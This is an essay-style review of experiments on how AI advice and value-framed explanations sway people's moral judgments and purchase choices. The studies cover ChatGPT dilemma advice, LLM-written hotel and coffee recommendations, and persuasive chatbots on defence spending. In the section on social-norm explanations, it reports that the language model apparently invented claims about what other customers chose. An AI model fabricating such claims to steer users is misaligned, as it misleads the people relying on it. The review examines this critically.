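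The advice in the first study is unusually close to a value-based explanation. The reason given for keeping the promise was that trust and integrity matter more than money, and the reason given for breaking it was what the extra $100 could do for the seller's own development. The 189 participants read four sentences of advice like this on each of six dilemmas, then marked their answers on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. Answers were about 13 points closer to the selfish option when the advice supported it than when the advice supported the altruistic option. Telling participants that the advice came from a philosopher instead of ChatGPT made no detectable difference, although they rated the philosopher as more trustworthy. All the advice included reasons, so the 13-point difference combines the effects of the recommendation and the reasons, which only the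 third study separates.

Their second study tested whether a bad record makes an AI less persuasive. The 490 participants first answered a dilemma, then asked their own questions to an "AdviceAI" that the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version answered one question about lazy teammates by recommending interpretive dance and potted plants. Participants rated its advice 71 points lower than the helpful version's on a 100-point scale. Both versions then gave the same four-sentence passage about the original dilemma, which changed participants' answers by about the same amount in both groups.

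That change averaged 18.5 points, which probably overstates the advice's influence. The researchers had picked the two dilemmas because advice on them had worked in the first study. The average also counts movement in either direction, so it includes people who simply marked the scale a little differently the second time. Both problems would affect the two versions equally, so they don't distort the comparison between versions.

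Landes and colleagues use these results to distinguish two ways of being persuaded. A parent who turns down the promotion because the chatbot seems to know best is deferring to it. A parent who reads the chatbot's reason and sees for themselves that evenings at home matter more is judging the reason. Both make the same decision, but only the second parent understands it any better. If people were persuaded mostly by the reasons, removing them should have made the advice less influential, but it didn't. The researchers conclude that people defer to advice case by case, when it seems good enough.

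Other recent experiments show that reasoned moral advice from AI can be influential, but not what the reasons add. Tamura and colleagues asked participants for a first answer, then showed them a video of ChatGPT writing a case against it from five perspectives. In the bridge dilemma, 37% reversed their judgment, as did 32% in a version where pulling a switch diverts the trolley. Every participant read a counterargument, so these rates can't be compared with a rate for advice without reasons. In a dissertation, Wolff similarly reports that people's first choices became much less stable when advice opposed them, about equally for AI and human advisers.

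### Do people look for reasons afterwards?

Krügel and colleagues explain their result by rationalisation. A dilemma is uncomfortable because each option has a serious moral drawback, and advice offers a way out. People follow it and then find a justification. On this account, an argument comes too late to influence the decision but still makes the advice look better, which would explain why arguments made the advice more plausible but not more influential. In *Justification optional*, a later version of the paper, they say more tentatively that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

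The account was devised to fit this experiment, so it has to be tested against other evidence. It predicts that people who find a decision hard will be the most eager to hand it over. Tamura and colleagues found that, in both dilemmas, people who rated their first judgment as difficult were more likely to reverse it. Neither general trust in AI nor previous use of chatbots predicted reversals. This is what one would expect if people wanted relief from the decision and did not much mind where it came from. But people who find a question difficult also have more reason to be swayed by a good argument, so the finding fits equally well with the more flattering account that the argument persuaded them.

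People also seem to be poor judges of what influenced them. In an earlier experiment by the same team, summarised in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% of participants said the advice had not affected their answer. Yet the answers they thought they would have given without it still leaned towards the advice they had read. People who don't notice that a recommendation influenced them will naturally credit the decision to their own reasons. The experiment doesn't establish whether the recommendation itself or an argument that came with it influenced the participants.

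*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) reports a paid experiment in which advice worked as an excuse. In it, 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning more for higher numbers. Some first read a passage, written by a person or a language model, that encouraged them either to be honest or to lie. Those encouraged to lie did so more than a group that read no advice, but encouragement to be honest had no effect. Both kinds of passage went through the same quality screening, so the difference probably reflects what people already wanted to do. However, participants stood to gain from lying, whereas people judging the footbridge dilemma gain nothing by approving of the push. The study also didn't test advice without a reason, so it can't show whether "report a six" alone would have been enough of an excuse.

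The finding about absurd reasons counts against the simplest version of rationalisation. If people only wanted a way out, advice with an absurd reason should influence them as much as advice with no reason, because they could ignore the reason and supply a better one. Landes and colleagues found signs that it influenced them less, so people apparently read the reasons closely enough to notice that something was wrong. They may check advice for obvious faults and accept it if they find none. If so, a bad reason would make advice less influential than giving no reason, and a good reason would not make it more influential.

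Evidence on how long the influence lasts also seems to count against rationalisation, though less than it first appears. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a language model that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Afterwards, people leaned towards the principle their model had defended. The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they followed rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they favoured the best overall outcome. Two weeks later, without the model, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. The researchers take this as a sign that people had absorbed the arguments.

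There are other explanations. The follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so people may have remembered their answers or wanted to be consistent. A justification that someone invents after the fact can also last for two weeks, and people may hold on to it more firmly because it is their own. Every participant who talked to a model got both its arguments and its verdicts, so 20 consistent verdicts alone might have had the same effect. In a second experiment, 274 people went on to rate new policies. Those who had talked to the rule-based model became more attached to rules, and this attachment was associated with lower support for policies ranging from mandatory vaccination to compulsory organ donation, none of which the model had discussed. Remembered answers are a less likely explanation for this result, although the model that argued from consequences had no comparable influence on policy views.

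Research without AI shows that reasons can change moral judgments, but often don't. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) let people decide a dilemma, then showed them reasons for the option they had chosen, the other option or both. They concluded that reasons are unlikely to change people's minds. But Stanley et al. (2019) found that people judged taboo acts more harshly when the researchers drew attention to harm that could have resulted, so at least one kind of reason affected their judgment. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* compared students on a moral philosophy course with students on other courses, and its results favour deliberation over after-the-fact rationalisation. However, a whole course gives students far more argument than a few lines from a chatbot would.

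Moral reasons thus seem to change few decisions when no adviser offers them, whereas advice can change a great many even when no reason is given. This comparison is across different studies and tasks, but it suggests that the recommendation is the main influence. It does not prove that people decide first and rationalise afterwards. A simpler possibility is that the argument was redundant, since anyone who reads "push the man" in the bridge dilemma can see that the point is to save five lives. People would then be responding to a reason that they supplied themselves before deciding.

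Plausibility ratings can't distinguish between these possibilities. There is a similar dispute about moral dumbfounding, where people stick to a moral judgment they can't justify. Some researchers set aside participants who endorsed a reason when shown one, arguing that the reason must have guided their judgment. *Reasons or rationalizations* challenges that step, because people can endorse a reason that had no part in their judgment. Similarly, a high plausibility rating doesn't show that the reason influenced the decision. A better test of whether rationalisation inflates the ratings would be to have some people rate the advice before they decide and others afterwards.

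### Why the results might differ

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that people responded differently to advice given without a reason. ChatGPT's bare recommendation produced an advice effect of 54 points. An argument could still have added to that, but the people who remained unmoved probably had firm convictions. Venerina and colleagues do not report how much the bare AI answers moved people, but their interviews suggest that it was not much. One participant thought the AI had not been fully trained, and another called it "a soulless machine". The researchers interviewed 20 people from each group and used the answers only as illustration, but if the bare advice had little influence, there was much more room for a reason to increase it.

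This fits the idea that people accept advice unless they notice a fault in it. On this view, an odd answer looks like a malfunction unless it cites a principle, which makes it look like a position. But most people also reject pushing in the bridge dilemma, and the recommendation to push was highly effective even without a reason. So unpopular advice does not always need a reason. It may need one when people can't easily think of the reason themselves, which would again make the argument for pushing redundant.

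Repetition may also have mattered. In the ChatGPT experiment, people saw a single piece of advice and had no record to judge it by. In the Russian experiment, they heard the same voice 18 times, and two-thirds of its answers were meant to sound wrong. A voice that keeps giving strange answers without explanation could lose credibility over the session, and giving reasons could prevent that. The AdviceAI study is some evidence against this, since a record of useless advice did not make the final passage less persuasive. But that passage contained four sentences of sensible reasons, which may have kept it persuasive. Nobody seems to have tested whether a bad record harms advice given without reasons more than advice given with them.

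Using many dilemmas also helps because a result from one dilemma may not apply to others. Many people already know the trolley problem and have a view on it. The 18 Russian dilemmas were less familiar in their details, but nearly all of them set one life against five, so they were less varied than one might expect from a set that large. The everyday dilemmas about laptops and used cars are closer to what people actually seek advice about, and in those dilemmas good reasons had no detectable effect beyond that of the advice alone.

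Answering aloud probably raised conformity in general. It may also be more awkward to contradict a speaker, even a synthetic one, who has given an argument than one who has only announced an answer. If awkwardness were the whole explanation, people should have returned to their own view on the private form, as they did after hearing the human majority, but almost none did. However, they wrote their answers immediately after speaking, and some may have stuck to what they had said to be consistent.

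The Russian study compared 83 people in its two AI groups, and the ChatGPT experiment compared 647. Small studies with significant results tend to overestimate effects, because only a large estimate reaches significance in a small sample. The difference in size matters somewhat less here because the Russian study averaged each person's answers over many dilemmas, which gives a more precise score than a single yes-or-no answer. The uncertain scoring is a better reason for caution than the sample size.

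In both experiments, the message with a moral reason was also longer than the advice alone. Participants who hear a voice speak for two more sentences pay attention to it for longer, and may think it more intelligent regardless of what it says. The effect in the Russian study could therefore come from the length, the sound of philosophical vocabulary or the principle itself. The longer message had no advantage in the ChatGPT experiment, so extra length doesn't always help, but it could still help in a spoken message.

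The ChatGPT experiment is the strongest evidence on whether adding a reason generally makes advice more influential. It was large and preregistered, it tested advice in both directions, and the laptop study had a consistent result despite using very different dilemmas. The Russian result is better treated as a hypothesis that reasons might matter more when they are hard to guess. If that is right, an appeal to the parent's career should add more to advice to turn the promotion down, where the reason is less obvious, than to advice to take it.

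## Is it enough to mention a value, or does the wording matter?

A chatbot can spell out a reason more or less fully. If it advises the parent to turn down the promotion, it could mention only that the present job ends at five. It could add that this leaves the evenings free for the children, or that being at home in the evenings is how a parent looks after them. The experiments on moral advice mostly compared giving a reason with giving none, so they can't show how much of the reason a chatbot has to spell out. Studies of online shopping are more useful here because researchers have tested several explanations for the same product.

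*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) reports two experiments, one on instant coffee (262 people) and one on hotels (267). People chose sustainable products more often when the explanation described a benefit to the environment or said that other customers had made the same choice. Naming the product's sustainable feature made no detectable difference. Sustainability is not one of Schwartz's ten values, but it serves universalism, which is one of them and includes concern for nature.

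### Four ways to recommend a hotel

Participants first picked the features they wanted, such as a dark roast or a hotel pool, and ranked them by importance. A program then recommended four products, two of which had a sustainable feature. For hotels this was an environmental certificate such as Green Key, and for coffee it was a claim about the packaging. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote two sentences about each product. Participants chose the product that appealed to them most and that they would consider buying or booking in real life.

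The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, which read different explanations for the two greener products. For one hotel, the explanations ran roughly like this:

| Group | Explanation (paraphrased) |
|---|---|
| Preference only | This central hotel has Wi-Fi, a pool and a restaurant. That covers everything you asked for. |
| Plain mention | This hotel has everything you asked for. We also recommend it for its Green Key certificate. |
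| Framing | This hotel has everything you asked for. Its Green Key certificate means that it does less harm to the environment and helps protect the planet for future generations. |
| Social norm | Many guests booking in this area have picked this hotel for its Green Key certificate. It has everything you asked for. |

The explanations for the other two products always covered only the participant's preferences. In the last three groups, the greener products also carried a visual badge.

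This study differs from the experiments on moral advice in two ways. First, the program recommended all four products, so every choice agreed with a recommendation. The useful measure is therefore the share of people who chose a greener product. Second, the preference-only group also read explanations, so the study does not compare explanations with recommendations given without them.

The researchers took several steps to make the four products equally attractive. They paired each greener product with an ordinary one that resembled it, which gave 46 pairs of coffees and 97 pairs of hotels in Vienna. For each participant, the program looked for four products that matched on the same top-ranked features. Without this step, someone who most wanted a pool might have chosen a certified hotel only because the uncertified ones had no pool. The researchers also replaced brand names with invented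 ones, used generic pictures assigned at random, hid prices and customer ratings, and shuffled the order. The matching seems to have worked, because the preference-only group chose a greener product 51% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

| Group | People | Chose a greener product | Odds ratio against preference only (95% interval) | Odds ratio against plain mention (95% interval) |
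|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 134 | 51% | – | – |
| Plain mention | 131 | 54% | 1.08 (0.66 to 1.77) | – |
| Framing | 134 | 69% | 2.39 (1.43 to 3.99) | 2.21 (1.31 to 3.73) |
| Social norm | 130 | 67% | 1.89 (1.14 to 3.15) | 1.75 (1.05 to 2.93) |

An odds ratio compares odds, not shares of people. In the preference-only group, about 104 people chose a greener product for every 100 who did not. With framing, about 223 people did so for every 100 who did not. The odds therefore roughly doubled, although the share of people choosing a greener product rose by only about a third. The published ratio of 2.39 is slightly higher than the raw ratio because it adjusts for age, environmental values and other differences between participants.

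The results for coffee and hotels were similar, which the researchers take as a sign the effect holds for both trivial and important purchases. But each experiment had only about 65 people per group, so a 20-point gap between the two could easily have gone undetected. Also, nobody paid for a hotel room, so choosing one may not have felt much more important than choosing coffee.

Halimeh and colleagues conclude that how an explanation presents sustainability matters, but merely mentioning it does not. The second claim is less certain than the first. Going by the raw shares, framing beat plain mention by 15 percentage points (95% interval about 3 to 27), and plain mention beat the preference-only explanation by 3 points (95% interval about −9 to +15). Plain mention may have had no effect, or a useful one that the study was too small to detect. The researchers had planned the sample size to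 detect an increase from 50% to about 71%.

### Better ratings, same choices

Plain mention did improve people's opinion of the explanations. When people in the preference-only group rated how much they agreed that the explanations had helped them choose, they averaged 5.34 on a seven-point scale. The average was 0.47 points higher with plain mention and 0.50 points higher with framing. Ratings of how convincing and informative the sustainability information was were also higher, by 1.20 points with plain mention and 1.67 with framing, but these differences are hard to interpret because the preference-only group had no sustainability information to rate.

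The first result need not be a contradiction, because information can help people choose without pushing them all in the same direction. For example, someone who suspects that certified hotels charge more might use the certificate to avoid them. Whatever the reason, a company that tested these explanations only with a questionnaire would have found plain mention and framing about equally helpful and missed the 15-point difference in choices.

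Framing and the social norm also made the choice feel easier, by 0.84 and 0.40 points respectively on a seven-point scale. Simply mentioning the value had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that framing and the norm gave people a simple way to decide between equally good options. But participants rated the difficulty after they had chosen, and a choice also feels easier once one option looks better than the rest, so the feeling of ease could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

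These effects are easier to detect because the hotels were carefully matched. When four hotels suit someone equally well and are listed without prices or reviews, a single sentence can determine which one they choose. Real hotels differ in ways that people care about more than a certificate. The parent's two options differ even more, in money, time and career prospects, so a well-worded sentence would probably affect that decision less.

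### Did only the wording change?

The framed explanations for coffee and hotels gave people more information than the plain mentions did, although the researchers describe the two as ways of presenting the same information. In the best-known framing experiments, the descriptions are equivalent, as with beef that is "75% lean" or "25% fat", yet people prefer the first. "Green Key certificate" is a fact about a hotel, while "does less harm to the environment" is a claim about what the certificate achieves. Someone who had never heard of Green Key could have learned what it does from the framed version, but the plain-mention group could learn from the badge only that the hotel was sustainable.

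The plain and framed explanations could differ in their basic facts as well as their wording. In the paper's example for a single coffee, the plain explanation mentions recycled packaging, while the framed one mentions recyclable packaging and says that choosing the coffee helps to reduce landfill. Recycled packaging is made from old material, whereas recyclable packaging reduces landfill only if the buyer recycles it. A packet can be both, but the two groups read about different advantages.

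The researchers had a second language model, GPT-5.2, check the explanations. It judged that 99.2% of the sustainability claims followed from the product's recorded feature, and two people who re-labelled a sample of the texts almost always agreed with it. This is good evidence that the model that wrote the explanations did not invent certificates. Even so, the framed explanations clearly contained more information than the others.

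The plain explanations did not name a value. The language model was instructed to name the feature without explaining it or using evaluative language, so participants read about packaging or a certificate and had to work out for themselves why it mattered. The framed explanations made that connection by mentioning a cleaner future or the planet that later generations will live on. Similarly, telling a loan applicant that their income was low is not a value-based explanation, but adding that the refusal protects them from debt makes it one.

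The study is therefore better evidence about leaving a value out than about merely naming it. Five versions of the advice to the parent show what it tested and what it did not:

| What the explanation contains | Advice to turn down the promotion | Tested with coffee and hotels? |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | "Your present job ends at five." | Yes, as plain mention |
| The name of a value | "This is the caring choice." | No |
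| A fact and a consequence | "Your present job ends at five, so you will be home for dinner." | Not separately |
| A fact, a consequence and a value | "Your present job ends at five, so you will be home for dinner, and being there is how you look after your children." | Yes, as framing |
| Other people's behaviour | "Many parents in your position have turned down a job like this." | Yes, as the social norm |

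Framing added both a consequence and an appeal to a value, so either could have produced the extra 15 points. People may have been responding mainly to new information about the consequence, with the language about future generations adding little. But if most of the gain came from the appeal to a value, an explanation could persuade people without telling them anything they did not know. Adding a group that read only about the consequence ("this hotel uses less energy and water") would help to separate the two effects.

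The moral-advice experiments suggest that a reason adds more when people can't easily guess it. The result also fits that suggestion, because few people know what a hotel must do to earn a Green Key certificate. The comparison is speculative, though, as the two kinds of decision have little else in common.

People who agreed more strongly that protecting nature guided their life were also more likely to choose a greener product, with the odds rising by about a third for each point on a seven-point scale. They answered these questions after choosing, so some may have given answers that fit what they had just picked. Adjusting for the answers also doesn't show whether framing persuaded people who cared little about nature. That would require comparing its effect across people with different values.

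### Customers who may not exist

The social norm explanations are a different case because participants read that other people chose the product for its sustainable feature, not that sustainability is good. Participants may have followed the crowd, as people do in conformity experiments, without caring about the environment. They may also have assumed that a popular hotel was good. Customer ratings were hidden, so a sentence about what other guests chose was the only sign of quality on the screen.

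The language model seems to have made up the customer behaviour in these statements. Its instructions called for a concrete observation about what similar customers "actually did", but supplied only the participant's preferences and the product's features, and the paper describes no records of purchases or bookings. The accuracy check would not have caught made-up behaviour, because it compared the sustainability claim with the product's recorded feature. For example, "Many guests chose this hotel for its Green Key certificate" would pass as long as the hotel had the certificate.

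Halimeh and colleagues point out that if a system embellished its environmental claims, any effect would be due to misinformation. The same applies if the system invents customers. The 67% is evidence of how people respond when told that others chose the greener product. It does not show that an honest system could achieve the same result, since real booking records might show that most guests ignore certificates or never mention them.

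People seem to find statements about other customers unconvincing when researchers ask them directly. In *Less is More*, Tran, Polat-Erdeniz and colleagues (2024) asked 158 people, mostly students, to rank six sustainability explanations for books, healthy food or cars from 1 (least persuasive) to 6 (most persuasive). For food and cars, explanations based on what most customers had done ranked last, averaging about 2.8, and those that cited experts ranked first, at about 4.5. For books, the top-ranked explanation offered a 25% voucher to customers who removed a book from their basket, which is more a financial incentive than a reason.

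This ranking does not contradict the coffee and hotel choices, because the explanation people ranked last of six could still be more persuasive than a plain fact, which the study did not include. But the contrast between the ranking and the choices would also make sense if people underestimate how much others influence them.

### The badge and the extra words

All three sustainability groups saw the same badge, so it cannot explain why their choices differed. But it limits what the study shows about text, because the researchers added it after a small pilot study in which text alone had much weaker effects. Framing may work mainly when something else has already drawn attention to the product. Plainly mentioning sustainability had no clear effect even with the badge, which makes that result more surprising.

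The explanations also differed in length. For the greener products, they averaged 29 words with plain mention, about 37 with framing or the social norm, and 34 in the preference-only group. The researchers tested whether people in the sustainability groups were more likely to choose a greener product when its explanation was longer than those of the other products. They found no clear sign of this (odds ratio 1.24, interval 0.84 to 1.84).

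They add that even the top of this interval is too low to account for the effects of framing and the social norm. That holds for both effects compared with the preference-only group, but the norm's advantage over plain mention was only 1.75. They also don't report how many extra words the ratio of 1.24 represents, so it can't be compared directly with a difference between groups. The choices themselves are better evidence, because people chose the greener products slightly less often after reading the preference-only explanations than after reading the plain ones, which were five words shorter. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effects, although the extra words in the framed version contained extra information.

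### Recipes and films

Experiments on food suggest that short or factual explanations can sometimes be enough. In *Nudging Healthy Choices*, El Majjodi, Starke and colleagues had 240 people choose from six recipes, three of them healthy. The recipes came with explanations from a language model, hashtags such as #HealthyEating and #LowCalorie, a traffic-light nutrition label, or nothing. The researchers report that these additions led people to choose healthier recipes. A hashtag contains no argument, so naming the value seems to have been enough here. However, #HealthyEating names the goal, while the plain explanations for coffee and hotels did not. The researchers also told the language model to put people off the unhealthy recipes, so the hashtags could both encourage healthy choices and discourage unhealthy ones, whereas nothing in the hotel study criticised the ordinary hotels.

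Starke, Musto and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me Why*, tested explanations that compared two recipes. In the second of two experiments, 504 people chose between paired recipes without an explanation, then chose again with one. Explanations led to healthier choices for first courses. The most effective explanations included those that compared the recipes' food features and those that stressed health risks, benefits or the person's lifestyle. A factual explanation can therefore influence choices when it shows how two options differ. The plain explanations for hotels described each hotel separately, so people had to compare them on their own.

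A study of film recommendations also found that the content of an explanation matters, although it did not involve values. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026) recommended films to 759 people in the United States. One group saw no explanation, another read a generic one that praised the film, and a third read a personalised one that linked the film to films they had seen. People then rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they were to watch the recommended film. Average willingness was 4.61 with no explanation, 4.36 with a generic one and 4.85 with a personalised one.

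All three differences were statistically significant in a simple comparison that treated up to ten ratings from the same person as if they came from different people. When the researchers allowed for repeated ratings, personalised explanations still raised willingness by 0.28 points, which was only just significant. Generic explanations lowered it by 0.23 points, which was no longer significant. The evidence that personalised explanations helped is therefore more reliable than the evidence that generic ones reduced willingness. In a preprint of the paper, Feng and colleagues describe a repeat with 140 people and a different language model. Personalised explanations again did best, but none of the effects on willingness to watch was significant.

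The two kinds of explanation also differed in tone, so some people may have been responding to the jokes. The generic text for *Interstellar* called it "a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness", while the personalised one compared it more soberly to *Inception* and *Gladiator*.

In both the film study and the hotel study, explanations that connected an option to something outside it did better than explanations that only described it. The personalised film explanations connected the film to the viewer's past, and the framed hotel explanations connected the hotel to the state of the planet. But the film study used only a list of films that people had seen, not whether they had liked them. A reference to a familiar film could have made the new one easier to picture without appealing to anything the viewer cared about.

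## Do explanations persuade more when they appeal to the user's own values?

Research on human persuasion suggests that they do, but the advantage is modest and some of it comes from avoiding appeals that put people off. There is little direct evidence on AI explanations, and most of the useful comparisons of messages that do and don't suit the reader's values come from research without AI.

### Moral reframing and message matching

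The social scientists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argue that political arguments often fail because people appeal to their own values instead of those of the person they want to convince. They propose moral reframing, which means defending the same position by appealing to the other person's values. A progressive might defend universal healthcare to conservatives as a way to keep the country strong. One of the replies about the promotion, "The higher salary will give your children security", does something similar. It appeals to a parent's concern for their children to argue against the choice that this concern would normally favour.

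In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) note in their review of earlier work that people rarely appeal to their listener's values unprompted, even when they could win a cash prize for being persuasive. A chatbot could do so in every conversation at almost no cost.

Individual experiments on moral reframing have had mixed results. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* tested arguments about the two main candidates in the 2016 US presidential election in two studies. In the second, the results within each political group were broadly as predicted. But the key test, whether an argument's effect depended on the reader's politics, was not significant for two of the three outcomes and only marginal for the third. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial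 Intelligence*, emphasising different moral concerns changed liberals' support for AI but not conservatives'.

*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants, on motivational matching, which means fitting a message to people's goals, needs or values. Matched messages were more persuasive than the comparison messages, with an average correlation of 0.20 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.22). In two groups of equal size, that is a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who read the matched message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time. Matching on other characteristics, such as age, usually has an average effect below 0.10.

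The effect also varied a good deal between experiments. It was larger when the comparison message conflicted with people's motivations, when researchers induced the motivation instead of measuring it, and when they matched the message to the situation instead of to lasting differences between people. A chatbot that looked up a user's value scores and gave a matching reason instead of a neutral one would meet none of these conditions, so 0.20 is probably too high an estimate for it.

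### Does matching help, or does mismatching hurt?

A message that matches people's values may persuade more of them than a mismatched one because the match wins people over or because the mismatch puts them off. Comparing both with a neutral message can separate these effects. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, included a neutral message in a preregistered experiment with 1,101 Americans, spread evenly from liberal to conservative. Each participant read one of three advertisements for an invented charity that aimed to reduce crime and improve relations between the police and the public. In the liberal version, the charity offered services such as education for people with criminal records. In the conservative version, it set up neighbourhood watch groups, and in the neutral version, it developed programmes with community leaders.

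The published regression predicts the following attitudes to the charity, in standard deviations above or below those of similar people who read the neutral version.

| Reader's politics | Liberal advertisement | Conservative advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal (one standard deviation left of average) | +0.03 | −0.99 |
| Average | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| Conservative (one standard deviation right of average) | −0.55 | −0.01 |

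For fairly typical liberals and conservatives, the matched advertisement did no better than the neutral one, and the mismatched one did much worse. Only people with stronger views would have noticeably preferred the matched version. People in the middle liked both political versions less than the neutral one, so a charity that didn't know its readers' politics would have done best to use the neutral version.

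However, besides appealing to different values, the advertisements described different programmes and openly stated which political side the charity's goals belonged to. A liberal might have disliked neighbourhood watch groups, or an organisation that called itself conservative, without objecting to security as a reason. A chatbot that tells the parent to take the promotion for financial security isn't describing a different option or naming a political side, so a mismatch with the parent's values might reduce its persuasiveness less.

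In an earlier experiment by the same team, 689 people read about volunteering at a recycling centre. Six of the seven versions described a drawback that threatened a particular reason for volunteering, and the seventh described general drawbacks. On a seven-point scale, people's intention to volunteer averaged 4.90 with general drawbacks, 4.01 when the threatened reason was a minor one for them and 3.54 when it was a major one. But someone who volunteers in order to learn has good reason to lose interest after reading that the supervisor may give inaccurate information. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people react to a reason they merely don't share.

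### One position, two kinds of moral argument

*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) compared different arguments for the same positions. It used Moral Foundations Theory, which lists different values from Schwartz's. Liberals tend to judge right and wrong mainly by care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Participants rated their agreement with nine positions, from −100 to 100, and rated them again about a week later. In between, one group read arguments from care and fairness, another read arguments from loyalty, authority or purity, and a third read nothing. One position was that cutting military funding would be a mistake. The argument from care and fairness was that the army protects human rights around the world, and the argument from loyalty, authority or purity was that military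 strength unites the country and deters its enemies.

After exclusions, 375 people remained. The table shows how far each group moved towards the positions, compared with people with the same politics who read no argument.

| | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority or purity |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | +8.9 points | −2.2 points (not significant) |
| Conservatives | +9.2 points | +8.0 points |

These shifts are small on a 200-point scale, but they amount to roughly half a standard deviation because the researchers averaged each person's answers over nine topics. Liberals moved 11 points further after arguments based on care and fairness than after the others. Conservatives responded about equally to both kinds of argument, as expected of people who hold both sets of values.

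Some of the arguments from loyalty and purity were odd. The one for universal healthcare was that it would purify America of infectious diseases spread by the uninsured, which many liberals would find offensive whatever their view of purity. But the same arguments moved conservatives, so they were not simply bad arguments. Participants' own moral scores also predicted how far they moved, even after adjusting for politics. Among people who read the care and fairness arguments, each extra point of support for those values on a 0-to-5 scale went with 10.7 points more movement.

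This is better evidence than the charity advertisements of what a value-based explanation might do, because the thing people were judging stayed the same. A mismatch also did much less harm, since the wrong kind of argument left liberals roughly where they would have been with no argument. If that holds for chatbots, an explanation that appeals to a value the user ranks low would be wasted but do little harm. An appeal to a value that nearly everyone holds, such as benevolence, would need no tailoring.

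An argument can also persuade without a moral appeal. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments (4,756 people in total) on messages opposing surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and non-moral messages both persuaded people. The moral messages also led people to see the issue in more moral terms, which may make them less willing to compromise.

### A chatbot discusses the defence budget

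*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this question that used an actual chatbot. In it, 336 Americans rated on an eight-point scale whether the United States should spend less or more on defence, before and after exchanging at least six messages with one of three chatbots. One chatbot argued for lower spending, one argued for higher, and one asked balanced questions.

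| Chatbot | People | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 99 | −0.44 |
| Neutral | 122 | −0.25 |
| Increase | 115 | +0.18 |

The three averages differ by more than chance would explain (F = 8.93, p < 0.001). The Increase chatbot moved people 0.43 points further up the scale than the neutral one (p = 0.009) and 0.63 points further than the Decrease chatbot (p = 0.0002). The gap between the Decrease and neutral chatbots was 0.19 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

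Wise and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both framed chatbots changed preferences compared with the neutral one. They point out that ratings in the Decrease group showed a statistically significant fall from before the conversation to after it. But ratings also fell after conversations with the neutral chatbot, so most of that fall may not have been caused by the Decrease chatbot's arguments. The data support an effect of the Increase chatbot, but the effect of the Decrease chatbot remains uncertain.

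The larger difficulty is that the value-framed chatbots differed from the neutral one in more than moral framing, although the paper describes an experiment that changed the framing and kept the facts the same. One value-framed chatbot was instructed to "persuasively convince the user to decrease the military budget", and the other to do the reverse. Both were also told to appeal to fiscal conservatism, or care with public money, without using the term. The Decrease chatbot was to stress lower deficits, and the Increase chatbot was to stress essential spending and the danger of excessive cuts. The neutral chatbot neither took a side nor appealed to a value.

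Neither comparison therefore isolates the effect of the value. Unlike the neutral chatbot, the framed chatbots both argued for a side and appealed to a value, so a chatbot that argued for a side without a value frame might have persuaded people just as well. The two framed chatbots nominally shared a value but took different sides. The 0.63-point difference between them is a kind of advice effect, showing that arguing for more or less spending can move people. Measuring how much of that difference came from fiscal conservatism would require a chatbot that argued for a side without appealing to that value.

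The facts probably varied too. A participant who moved from 3 to 6 after talking to the Increase chatbot mentioned technology, jobs and the security of trade routes. Those who talked to the Decrease chatbot often mentioned schools and healthcare. These are claims about what the money would achieve, and people may have responded to them more than to any appeal to thrift. Wise and colleagues cite a large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which training and prompting affected a language model's persuasiveness more than personalisation did, and prompts that called for dense information worked best.

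The researchers recruited 514 people but dropped 178 of them (35%) for connection errors, too few messages or an unfinished survey. This could bias the comparison if different kinds of people quit depending on which chatbot they used.

### Did anyone move the other way?

A backfire is a shift in attitude away from the position a message argues for. Wise and colleagues report backfires in 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the Increase chatbot and in 12 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the Decrease chatbot. They attribute these to a clash of values and suggest that such backfires may be more common than backfires after factual corrections. Early experiments suggested that correcting a false belief could strengthen it, but large replications found that this rarely happens.

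The paper also gives the share of each group that moved in each direction, and these figures tell a different story.

| Politics | Chatbot | People | Moved towards more spending | No change | Moved towards less spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Decrease | 46 | 11% | 54% | 35% |
| Liberal | Neutral | 68 | 13% | 74% | 13% |
| Liberal | Increase | 62 | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| Conservative | Decrease | 35 | 34% | 43% | 23% |
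| Conservative | Neutral | 35 | 26% | 57% | 17% |
| Conservative | Increase | 33 | 48% | 39% | 12% |

The 32 liberals described as cases of backfire are the 52% who did not change their rating. Only seven liberals (11%) moved away from the Increase chatbot's position, slightly less than the 13% who moved the same way after talking to the neutral chatbot. One person the paper presents as a case of backfire chose 5 before the conversation and said afterwards that the choice "hasn't changed at all". This participant had argued angrily with the chatbot and came away with more reasons for the same view. This resistance may have made the person harder to persuade later, but their attitude did not move in the opposite direction.

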